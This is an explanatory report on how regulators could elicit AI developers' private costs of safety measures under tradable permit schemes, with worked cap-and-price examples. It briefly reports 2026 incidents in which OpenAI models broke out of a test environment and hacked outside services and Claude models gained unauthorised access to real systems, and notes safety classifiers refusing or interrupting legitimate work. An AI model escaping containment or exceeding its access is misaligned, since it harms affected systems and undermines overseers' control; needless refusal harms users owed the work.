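# Eliciting Developers' Private Costs of Safety Measures under Regulatory Permit Schemes

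## Setting a cap without knowing what safety costs

In a tradable permit scheme, also called cap-and-trade, a regulator limits the total amount of a harmful activity, issues permits for that amount, and requires every firm to hold one permit for each unit it causes. Firms can buy and sell the permits. The best-known schemes limit air pollution. In 2026 several authors proposed similar schemes for artificial intelligence, in which AI developers would need permits for computation, chips or robots.

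To set the cap well, the regulator has to know what it would cost developers to manage with fewer permits. Developers know this much better than the regulator does and often gain by misstating it. Eliciting private costs means writing the scheme's rules so that honest reporting is in developers' interest. Economists worked out most of the theory for polluting factories, and applying it to AI developers requires extra assumptions.

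### Permits, caps and prices

A permit is a tradable right to one unit of the regulated activity or risk. This unit, called a risk unit here, depends on the scheme and might be a tonne of carbon dioxide or an hour of computation. The cap is the total number of permits the regulator issues.

The European Union launched the largest carbon market in 2005. Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that the authorities issued too many permits, the price crashed, and critics declared the scheme a failure before regulators tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%. When a cap is set too high, outside observers can see it in the permit price, which falls, as it did here, because there are more permits than firms need.

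Governments either sell permits to firms, usually at auction, or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that governments often choose free allocation because they fear firms will otherwise move somewhere with laxer rules. Under "grandfathering", a firm gets permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Under "benchmarking", it gets permits equal to its output multiplied by a target for emissions per unit of output. Under either method, firms can sell permits they don't need.

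The price then settles where the number of permits that firms want equals the number available. *Mean-field model for pollution abatement via cap and trade mechanism* (2026) bases its whole analysis on this balance. In its model, the regulator moves the price by choosing how many new permits to release. The paper also assumes the regulator can never withdraw permits, so a cap that starts too loose would stay loose until firms used up the surplus.

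A developer that holds one fewer permit has to remove one more risk unit, for example by testing longer or holding back a product. The cost of doing so, including lost revenue and delay, is its marginal cost of safety, and this is the most it will pay for a permit. Its permit demand curve, which shows how many permits it wants at each price, therefore traces its marginal cost of safety, and a regulator who knew the curve would know the costs.

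### Where the best cap lies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI developers together cause 100 risk units when unrestrained, and that their total demand for permits gives a price of $(100 − x) million when x permits are issued. The first risk unit they remove costs them next to nothing, the fiftieth about $50 million, and the last about $100 million. Suppose also that marginal harm, the damage to society from one more risk unit, is $x million, so it starts small and grows with each unit added.

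At a cap of 80, withdrawing one permit costs developers about $20 million and spares society about $80 million in damage, so the regulator should withdraw it. At a cap of 30, one more permit is worth $70 million to developers and causes $30 million in damage, so the regulator should issue it. At a cap of x, the two amounts are equal when 100 − x = x, so the regulator should set the cap at 50, which gives a permit price of $50 million.

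The totals also show that 50 is the best cap. Developers' total cost of safety at cap x is (100 − x)²/2 and total harm is x²/2. At 50, each is $1,250 million, for a sum of $2,500 million. The sum is $2,600 million at 40 or 60, and $5,000 million with no cap. Economists call the cap of 50 efficient, but that does not make it safe. Half of the original risk remains because the regulator has judged that removing more would cost more than it is worth. The example also assumes that the regulator knows the harm curve, which is a generous assumption for AI.

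Trading permits can also lower the total cost of safety, even when the regulator has no cost information. Suppose the risk in the example comes from a large developer, which would cause 80 risk units if left alone, and a small one, which would cause 20. At any price, the large developer wants four times as many permits as the small one. The regulator, knowing none of this, gives 30 permits to the large developer and 20 to the small one. The small developer then has every permit it could use and does no safety work. The large one has to remove 50 units, the last of them at a cost of $62.5 million, while the small one could remove its first unit for almost nothing. So the small developer sells ten permits to the large one at $50 million each. The large developer then removes 40 units and the small one removes ten. The last unit costs each of them $50 million, and the total cost of safety drops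 from about $1,563 million to $1,250 million.

But trading does nothing to correct the size of the cap. At a cap of 80, developers would also share out the safety work as cheaply as possible, trading until the price was $20 million, and society would be left with far too much risk.

The permit price gives the regulator some information. A regulator who sees permits trade at $20 million under a cap of 80, and who believes that marginal harm there is $80 million, can conclude that the cap is too loose, but not by how much. Demand curves of 100 − x, 60 − x/2 and 180 − 2x all give a price of $20 million at 80 permits, yet the best caps for them are 50, 40 and 60. The level of risk before regulation gives a second point on the curve, where the price is zero, but the regulator would still be guessing at the curve's shape for caps it has never tried.

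The regulator could tighten the cap in steps and watch the permit price, but the excess risk would continue in the meantime. Developers would also notice that the current price affects the next cap, so they would have the same incentive to misrepresent their costs in their bids as if the regulator had asked for them directly.

### Private costs and unverifiable costs

The obvious remedy is for the regulator to ask developers for their costs. In a cost report, a developer tells the regulator its permit demand curve. The problem with these reports depends on what kind of information the regulator lacks.

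A private cost is one that the developer knows and the regulator does not. Many private costs can still be verified. If a developer spends $3 million on an outside laboratory's safety tests, an auditor can ask for the invoice. An unverifiable cost is one that no auditor or court could establish, even after the event. Suppose a developer delays a model by three months and says that it lost $400 million in sales. No record shows what it would have sold without the delay. The developer itself may have only an estimate, though a better one than anyone else's.

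A regulator can threaten inspection and fines to discourage a developer from misstating a cost that is private but verifiable. Inspection cannot expose a false claim about an unverifiable cost, so the regulator has to design the scheme so that the developer does not want to make one. Safety costs include both kinds, and the permit demand curve adds them together without distinguishing them.

### Which way developers want to lie

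Whether a regulated firm overstates or understates its costs depends on what the regulator does with the report.

Take free allocation first, and suppose the regulator sets the cap where reported demand meets marginal harm. Honest reports give 50 permits. If developers instead report 140 − x, the regulator finds the crossing at 70 and gives away 70 permits. Developers now have to remove only 30 risk units, and their safety costs fall from $1,250 million to $450 million. Harm rises by $1,200 million, so society as a whole is $400 million worse off. A bolder lie does better still: a report of 200 − x yields a cap of 100, which is no restriction whatever. (A developer with far more free permits than it needs can be an exception, since a larger cap lowers the price at which it sells.)

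If the regulator uses the reports to set a price and sells permits at that price to anyone who wants them, the scheme works like a tax on risk, and developers gain by understating the cost of safety. Honest reports lead to a price of $50 million per permit. Developers buy 50 permits for $2,500 million and spend $1,250 million on safety, for a total of $3,750 million. If they instead report 60 − x, reported demand meets marginal harm at 30, and the regulator charges $30 million. Developers then buy 70 permits for $2,100 million and spend $450 million on safety, for a total of $2,550 million, which is $1,200 million less than with honest reports.

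Both lies result in 70 risk units instead of 50. In both cases, developers want more permits and a lower price, so they overstate their costs if their reports determine the number of permits and understate them if the reports determine the price.

Developers still gain by exaggerating their costs if the regulator auctions the permits but calculates the cap from their reports. Exaggerating raises the cap from 50 permits to 70, which lowers the price from $50 million each to $30 million and developers' total bill from $3,750 million to $2,550 million. Understating their costs under a tax reduces the bill by the same amount. Since developers want to exaggerate when reports set a quantity and understate when reports set a price, a scheme in which reports affect both might balance the two incentives. The economist Evan Kwerel designed such a scheme in 1977.

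Either lie would show up in the permit price. A regulator who read a report of 140 − x would expect 70 permits to trade at $70 million but would see them trade at $30 million. It might then accuse the developers of exaggerating, and they could reply that safety work turned out easier than they had feared, or that a rival's product had made the delayed model worth less than they thought. No auditor can refute these explanations if the cost is unverifiable.

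### Permit proposals for AI

Three permit proposals for AI appeared in the first seven months of 2026. They count different things and serve different purposes.

Christoph's article, which the World Economic Forum published in February, comes closest to the scheme in the example. Its unit is risk-adjusted compute, where compute means the computation used to train a model. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would help set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a run uses 1,000 units of compute and that better safeguards lower its multiplier from 1.2 to 0.9. The developer then needs 300 fewer permits, and it will install the safeguards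 if they cost less than those permits. Permits would be auctioned and could then be traded, and the scheme would be enforced through random audits and escalating penalties.

Compute is attractive because cloud companies already meter and bill it. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold. The multiplier has to account for the difference between compute and harm, so the scheme is only as good as the ratings behind the multiplier. Under the scheme, nobody asks developers what safety costs them. The article also gives no method for choosing the cap, beyond the observation that carbon markets took years to calibrate.

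The second proposal is part of *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a long scenario from July that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of robots and compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's central rule, under which permits to build robots or compute go to the highest bidder and holders can trade them freely. The state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper treats the arrangement as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, though harder to evade than an ordinary tax because firms pay before they build.

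Each permit covers a robot or a quantity of computing hardware, and permits are sold to the highest bidder. Bidders do not report their costs. The cap comes from a limit on growth. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the scenario, total robot and compute production may grow "only" fourfold a year, and in 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s (Nvidia AI chips). A robot permit then costs on the order of $200,000.

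That price would show only what one more robot was worth to the firm that wanted it most, which is one point on the demand curve. The reviewer suspects that the true figure would be higher, and expects a harder dispute over how large each country's cap should be. Per-capita limits would cut into China's lead over the United States, while Americans would object to limits based on present numbers. A cap negotiated this way could be above, below or at the level where the marginal cost of safety equals marginal harm.

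In a January paper revised in May, Bornstein and Bedi propose permits to promote energy efficiency and give academics and small companies better access to AI, rather than to improve safety. Their "AI Allowances" are units of electrical power that a company may spend on inference, the running of a finished model for its users. They leave training out because they fear that capping it would harm research. A governing body would give out the allowances for free, using a benchmarking formula that multiplies a company's volume of computation by a standard for watts per operation and an adjustment factor. Companies could trade allowances or save them for later years. To apply the formula, the governing body would need to measure computation and energy, but it would not need to know a developer's costs.

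Because each company's allocation under this scheme grows with its own volume of computation, the total grows as well unless the standard tightens fast enough, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed cap. The proof that it reduces computation also takes the permit price as given. In the model, a company picks its amount of computation x to maximise −x⁻ᵏ − ax, where the first term is the loss from poor model performance, k sets how quickly more computation reduces that loss, and a is the running cost per operation. The best choice is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With a positive permit price b it becomes (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The result is the same whether the company receives allowances for five units and buys about two more, or receives allowances for ten and sells about three.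 The model does not determine how many allowances would produce that price, or whether it is the right price.

None of the three proposals is in force. Christoph asks readers to imagine a framework, and Bornstein and Bedi label theirs a call to action. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July essay defending Plan A, says that nobody expects governments to pass the plan immediately and that the plan's scenario keeps it outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. The essay does cite rules that the US government adopted in January 2026 as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must identify their customers and submit chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. A permit scheme would need similar monitoring, but the requirements the essay lists do not cap the number of chips.

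## What safety measures cost developers and why outsiders cannot check

A developer's permit demand curve combines very different costs, from the electricity a monitoring program uses to the customers who leave during a delay. AI safety researchers call the total the safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. In the running example with a cap of 50, the safety tax is the developers' total cost of $1,250 million, not the marginal cost of $50 million.

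Jensen and colleagues model how the tax can grow as systems improve. In their model, safety is s = A·Xᵅ·p^(−θ), where X is the compute spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α sets how quickly more compute improves safety, and θ sets how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it performs better. To hold s constant, a developer has to raise X in proportion to p^(θ/α). Doubling performance at the same level of safety therefore takes four times the safety compute if α = 0.5 and θ = 1, but no additional safety compute if θ = 0. θ can be negative when only safe products perform well in the market. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but dangerous. To predict the tax, a regulator would need to know α and θ, which both depend on the developer's own technology.

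### Computing power

The best published figures concern classifiers, which are smaller models that read a user's request and the main model's answer and block exchanges about, say, making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run its model Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement that needs 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, this fits the roughly 1% of extra computation given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

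Most of the saving came from reusing values that the model already computes as it writes an answer. The new system applies a simple formula, called a linear probe, to those values. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more computation. Testers also found serious weaknesses less often in the new system, at about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

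These percentages depend on what the developer divides by. Anthropic's 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its inference (a hypothetical share), monitoring would take 5% of its total inference compute. OpenAI's system also does more than Anthropic's classifiers. It watches AI agents during training and testing, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that review all of the agent's actions. The company adds that the compute required varies a good deal between workloads, so a regulator could not apply one developer's percentage to another.

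The computing cost of safeguards is private but largely verifiable. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could check most of it. A cloud company that rents out the chips could not, because it sees the total computation and cannot easily tell a monitoring program from any other program.

### Staff, testing and security

Staff costs look just as easy to check, since every company keeps a payroll. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally train new models, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before the assignment ended.

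Suppose that an engineer costs $1 million a year, including salary and overheads. The 150 engineers would then cost $12.5 million a month, which an auditor could confirm. But Anthropic would have paid them anyway. It gave up the work they would otherwise have done, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* quotes the company as saying that the effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. That work might have been worth far more or far less than $12.5 million a month, and an auditor could not tell which from the payroll.

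Payments to outside testers are easier to check. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to break their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked universally. Bank records would show what Anthropic paid, but even Anthropic is less certain how much work it got. The researchers used usage logs and the testers' own reports to estimate that the testers worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

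Invoices show what a developer spends on security equipment and software, but security measures also slow people down. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems, and OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any research program that runs code written by a model. An auditor can confirm that these controls exist, but the hours researchers lose working around them do not appear in any account.

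### Refused requests and withheld abilities

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's web summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system's classifier flagged 0.05% of queries over a month.

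Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation in their side-by-side comparison of systems, which makes the drop only about a third. The versions and settings differed, so both comparisons may be right. Still, a developer reporting to a regulator could choose whichever baseline suited it.

Counting refusals is also much easier than estimating what they cost the developer. The month-long trial was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a classifier runs alongside the live system without blocking any requests. Such a trial shows how often users would be refused, but not how they would respond. A student might rephrase the question, while a company whose agent stopped halfway through an overnight job might cancel its contract. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the checks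 on Astra, its new flagship model, can interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no direct link to cybersecurity, and that it expects more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. OpenAI would have a record of each interruption and of any customer who then left, but often not of why the customer left.

Developers also lose sales when they withhold some of a model's abilities. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first and to widen access for defensive work later. OpenAI knows who got access but can only guess how many others would have paid for it. A waiting list would help little, because people can join one without paying.

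### The pauses of 2026

The largest safety costs that developers accepted in 2026 came from stopping work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

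Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, and stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training has since resumed.

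Both companies described these steps in public, so a regulator could confirm them, but their cost is harder to establish. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum there or in its later post on Astra. A regulator could estimate the cost as two weeks' rent on the chips reserved for the paused training. That figure would probably be too high, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research, and may have used some of the chips for that work. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it disclosed that security concerns had delayed the training of a powerful new model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, but a regulator cannot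 work out the cost of the delay from a company-wide total.

### Why delay is the hardest cost to verify

Estimating the cost of a delay requires knowing when the model would otherwise have been released, what it would have earned from that date, and how much of that money will still arrive later. Outsiders do not know even the first of these for OpenAI's Astra model. The timing of its release was already unclear before OpenAI slowed its development in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

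Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, or about $90 million a day. A developer of this size that released a model two weeks late might claim to have lost two weeks' revenue, about $1.26 billion, but customers would have kept paying for the old model in the meantime. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the loss is about $126 million. If customers who wanted it simply bought it two weeks later, the developer lost little more than the interest. If some of them went to a rival and stayed there, the loss could exceed $1.26 billion. The developer's bank statements would be the same in all these cases, because the cases differ only in sales that never took place.

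In a settled industry, an accountant could estimate the missing sales from past ones, but AI companies have grown too fast for that. Anthropic's revenue, $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, grew fourteenfold in a year, and a small change in the assumed growth rate changes the estimate by billions of dollars. Even actual revenue depends on how companies count it. A report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş*, traces a $20 billion difference between projections of OpenAI's revenue to an accounting choice. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, and OpenAI had not been doing so.

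Even an auditor with all of a developer's documents could not strictly verify the cost of a delay, because that cost depends on what customers would have done without the delay.

### Work that serves both safety and sales

Much safety work also makes a product better. OpenAI trained Astra to stay within the limits that users and operators set, which reduces the risk of another break-in. Businesses also want an agent that does only what they authorised. Economists call this spending a joint cost, and accountants have several defensible ways to divide it.

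Suppose that a training programme costs $10 million, removes one risk unit, and improves the model enough to add $7 million in profit. A developer could record the whole $10 million as safety spending, or half of it. The permit demand curve should use $3 million, the net amount the developer gives up to remove the risk unit. If the extra profit were $12 million, the developer would run the programme without any regulation, so the removal of that risk unit should not be attributed to permits. The correct figure therefore depends on a sales forecast, which raises the same problem as delay.

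*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a related problem. Some laws apply only to models whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of compute, and developers would like to stay under the threshold. Casper and colleagues want regulators to count everything that goes into a model, including failed experiments. As an example of incomplete accounting, they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

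They exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law does not discourage it. They concede that this work cannot be cleanly separated from work that improves the model, so they would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

If a permit scheme drew the same line between safety and other work, developers would again have a reason to label work as safety. A developer trying to stay below a threshold wants that label because safety work doesn't count toward the threshold. A developer whose cost report determines how many free permits it gets wants the label because it makes its costs look higher. The rules would also need some additions for permits. Casper and colleagues define development in a way that leaves out human labour, so an account based on their definition would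 omit Anthropic's 150 engineers.

### Costs that developers hide and costs they do not know

Besides withholding what it knows, a developer may describe its costs differently to different audiences. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If this reading is right, the company could have reason to make safety look cheap to investors and expensive to a regulator that gives out free permits. A regulator could compare the two accounts, though a prospectus need not contain anything as specific as a permit demand curve.

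Visible equipment can also limit how far a firm can misstate its costs. In *Little Green Lies*, Munro (2016) gives the example of a factory with a gleaming chimney and a new processing unit from a well-known supplier, which will struggle to pass for an old plant with high costs. He cites research finding that the age and capacity of Chinese coal-fired power stations were highly predictive of their marginal cost of cutting carbon dioxide. AI regulators have less evidence to work from. Power stations last for decades, which gives researchers time to compare them, whereas Anthropic's classifiers of January 2025 had a far cheaper successor within a year.

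Some costs are unknown even to the developer. Anthropic audited its models for dangerous tendencies before they broke into outside systems, but it admits in its later assessment of the incidents that the audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it found. If a regulator had asked the company in June what it would cost to make those models safe, an honest answer would probably have been too low, because the company did not know how much was wrong.

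Honest developers can also disagree about what safety costs. Jensen and colleagues let the competitors in their model hold different beliefs about A, the productivity of safety work. A developer that believes A is higher expects safety to cost less, so two developers with identical technology but different beliefs about A would honestly report different costs to the regulator.

A well-designed payment can make it worthwhile for a developer to reveal its best estimate, and audits, discussed later, can catch some false reports. Neither can make the estimate more accurate than the developer's own knowledge allows. If all developers underestimate the cost of safety for the same reason, the scheme will set the wrong cap even if they all report honestly.

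### How earlier forecasts turned out

Environmental and workplace regulation has a longer record of cost forecasts. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with studies done after the rules took effect. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), they found that the forecast of total cost had been too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

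Exaggeration by industry is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Regulators made most of the forecasts themselves, although industry supplies much of the data behind such forecasts, so some exaggeration could still have crept in. Harrington and his co-authors also found that forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing one tonne of a pollutant, were often accurate for rules from the two main American agencies for the environment and workplace safety. The wrong ones were too low about as often as too high.

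A forecast of a rule's total cost can be wrong even when the forecast of its unit cost is right, because forecasters also misjudge how much the rule will achieve. If a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter and only 60 do, the total is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the forecast price was correct. Harrington and his co-authors attribute these errors to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing what firms would have done without the rule. Unit costs matter more for a permit scheme because the marginal cost of safety is a unit cost. A regulator who used past errors in total-cost forecasts to measure how much firms exaggerate would correct their reports by too much.

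For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, forecasters consistently overestimated unit costs, and unforeseen innovation appears to have been an important reason. This is plausible because a firm that pays for each tonne of pollution can cut it in any way it likes, including cheaper ways that a rule requiring a particular filter would leave little room for. Exaggeration by firms works less well as the main explanation. Firms facing ordinary rules also want regulators to think that compliance is expensive, yet forecasts of unit costs for those rules were not consistently too high. The evidence is thin, because the sample has only 28 rules and could include only those whose costs someone had gone back to study.

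The extra computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, which shows how large the effect of innovation can be in AI. No permit scheme was in place, so the company could not gain free permits by reporting a high figure. If anything, Sharma and colleagues had a reason to make the figure look low in 2025, since they were arguing that the system was practical to deploy. If a developer in a permit scheme had reported 23.7% and a regulator later found it using 1%, the regulator might well have suspected a lie.

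## Price floors and ceilings fixed in advance

A regulator can avoid false cost reports by not asking developers to report their costs. It estimates the cost of safety itself, chooses a cap and perhaps a price floor and ceiling, and publishes them before trading starts. Developers then buy and sell permits as they like, and they can't change the rules by misstating their costs. But the regulator's estimate will often be wrong, and how much harm the error does depends on which rules it chose.

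In the running example, the regulator expected permit demand of 100 − x. Suppose it also allows for demand of 80 − x if safety work is cheaper than expected, and 120 − x if it is more expensive. Marginal harm is still $x million. The best number of permits is then 40, 50 or 60, and the best price is $40 million, $50 million or $60 million. The regulator has to set its rules before it knows which case holds.

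### A fixed number of permits or a fixed price

If demand turns out to be 120 − x, a cap of 50 permits is too tight. Developers would pay almost $70 million for one more permit, which would cause about $50 million in harm. This $20 million gap shrinks steadily to zero as the number of permits rises to 60, so the loss to society is ½ × 10 × $20 million, or $100 million. If demand turns out to be 80 − x, the cap is ten permits too loose and the loss is again $100 million.

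A fixed price of $50 million causes the opposite errors. Developers buy 70 permits when demand is 120 − x, ten too many, and 30 when demand is 80 − x, ten too few. Each error costs $100 million.

The two rules tie here only because the cost and harm curves are equally steep. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), derived a formula for the general case. Treating both curves as straight lines near the best outcome, he found that the expected advantage of a fixed price over a fixed quantity is

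Δ = σ²/(2C″) + σ²B″/(2C″²)

Here C″ is the slope of the marginal cost of safety, or how much more each further unit of risk costs to remove than the one before. B″, the slope of the marginal benefit of removing risk, is negative because each further unit removed prevents less harm. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost.

The first term is the money society saves under a fixed price because developers do more safety work when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. This makes total risk vary, and the second term is the resulting loss. Marginal harm rises with total risk, so ten extra units of risk do more damage than ten fewer units prevent. In the running example, C″ is 1 and B″ is −1, so the terms cancel.

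Suppose that marginal harm is still $50 million at 50 units but rises by $1.5 million per unit. If demand is 120 − x, the best number of permits is 58. The fixed cap loses $80 million, compared with $180 million for the fixed price. The formula gives the same difference, since an error of 20 makes σ² equal to 400, and 200 − 300 = −100. If marginal harm were flat at $50 million, the fixed price would lose nothing and the cap would lose $200 million.

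A cap does better than a price when harm rises steeply, and worse when it doesn't. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, gives carbon dioxide as a case for a price. Five or ten years of emissions add little to the stock already in the atmosphere, so marginal harm barely changes over that time. One case for a cap, from his older paper, is a river close to the point where people can no longer swim in it.

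The formula omits the regulator's uncertainty about harm because it makes both rules worse by the same amount, as long as errors about harm are unrelated to errors about cost. This condition is doubtful for AI, since a more capable model may be both more expensive to hold back and more dangerous. Suppose that demand turns out to be 120 − x and marginal harm x + 20. The best number of permits is still 50, so the cap causes no loss, while a fixed price of $50 million leads to 70 permits and a loss of $400 million. Weitzman shows in a footnote that a positive correlation of this kind always strengthens the case for a cap. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, study lasting cost shocks that shift the cost and harm curves together. In their model of carbon dioxide, these shocks matter as much as the slopes of the curves for choosing between a tax and a cap.

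### Combining a cap with two prices

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining tradable permits with a subsidy for each permit a firm leaves unused and a charge for each unit of pollution beyond the permits it holds. No firm would sell a permit for less than the subsidy or pay more for one than the charge, so the subsidy acts as a price floor and the charge as a price ceiling.

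Suppose the cap is 50 permits, the price floor is $40 million and the ceiling is $60 million. If demand is 80 − x, the fiftieth permit is worth only $30 million, so developers leave ten permits unused and collect $400 million for them. If demand is 120 − x, they cause ten units of risk beyond their permits and pay $600 million. If demand is 100 − x, permits trade at $50 million and neither the floor nor the ceiling applies. Total risk is 40, 60 and 50 units respectively, the best outcome in each case.

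The collar fits perfectly only because its floor and ceiling equal the best prices in the two outer cases. If demand is 110 − x, the price reaches the $60 million ceiling at 50 permits, so developers have no reason to exceed the cap. The best number would be 55, so society loses $25 million, the same as under a plain cap. If demand is 140 − x, developers cause 80 units of risk when 70 would be best. Society then loses $100 million, compared with $400 million under a plain cap.

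Weitzman notes that a well-chosen combination can never do worse on average than either rule alone, because both are special cases of it. If the floor and ceiling are equal, the collar is a fixed price. If they are so far apart that the permit price never reaches either, it is a fixed cap. The guarantee doesn't hold if the regulator chooses the limits badly. When demand is 120 − x and marginal harm is x + 20, the collar above allows ten units too many and loses $100 million, while the plain cap loses nothing.

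A regulator could also add more steps, so that the price rises a little with every few permits. Ambec and Coria (2020), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, explain that Roberts and Spence's mixture has an advantage because it follows the shape of the harm curve more closely than a single price or quantity can. With a step for every permit, the schedule would match marginal harm exactly. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, explain that if a single firm faces such a schedule and pays for each unit at that unit's own price, it stops at the best level whatever its costs are, and the regulator never needs to know them.

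With several firms, the schedule works less well unless they can trade. A large firm would reach a higher step than a small one, and would pay more to remove its last unit of pollution. Roberts and Spence's scheme deals with this by letting firms trade. Kennedy and colleagues warn, however, that trading makes the scheme harder to administer, and that its best settings can be solved for exactly only under very special conditions.

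A large developer creates another problem if every permit sells at the same price. Suppose that one developer is the only buyer, that it values one more permit at $(100 − x) million when it holds x, and that the price of every permit is $x million when it buys x of them. Each further permit raises the price of all the others, so the developer stops at about 33 permits instead of the 50 it would buy if it could not influence the price. It does this without making a false statement to the regulator.

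### What a ceiling gives up

Under a plain cap, total risk cannot exceed 50 units if developers obey the rules. Under a price ceiling of $60 million, they may cause as much risk as they are willing to pay for. Whether this matters depends on how fast harm rises with risk. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient because some airlines could spare a plane far more cheaply than others. But if the organisers only offer a price per flight, too few planes may come and people may die.

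Suppose that marginal harm is $x million up to 60 units and $500 million per unit after that, perhaps because the people who repair the damage can handle only so many incidents at once. If demand turns out to be 140 − x, also in millions of dollars, developers pay the ceiling price of $60 million per unit and cause 80 units. The last 20 units save them $1.4 billion in safety costs and do $10 billion of harm, so the net loss is $8.6 billion compared with stopping at 60 units, the best total. A plain cap of 50 units would have lost $300 million compared with the same total.

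The regulator can limit this danger by selling extra permits at the ceiling price only from a reserve of fixed size. With a reserve of ten, total risk can't exceed 60 units, but in this case the permit price would rise to $80 million. The regulator can guarantee a maximum price or a maximum amount of risk, but not both. Economists call a ceiling with a limited reserve a soft ceiling, and one with unlimited sales a hard ceiling.

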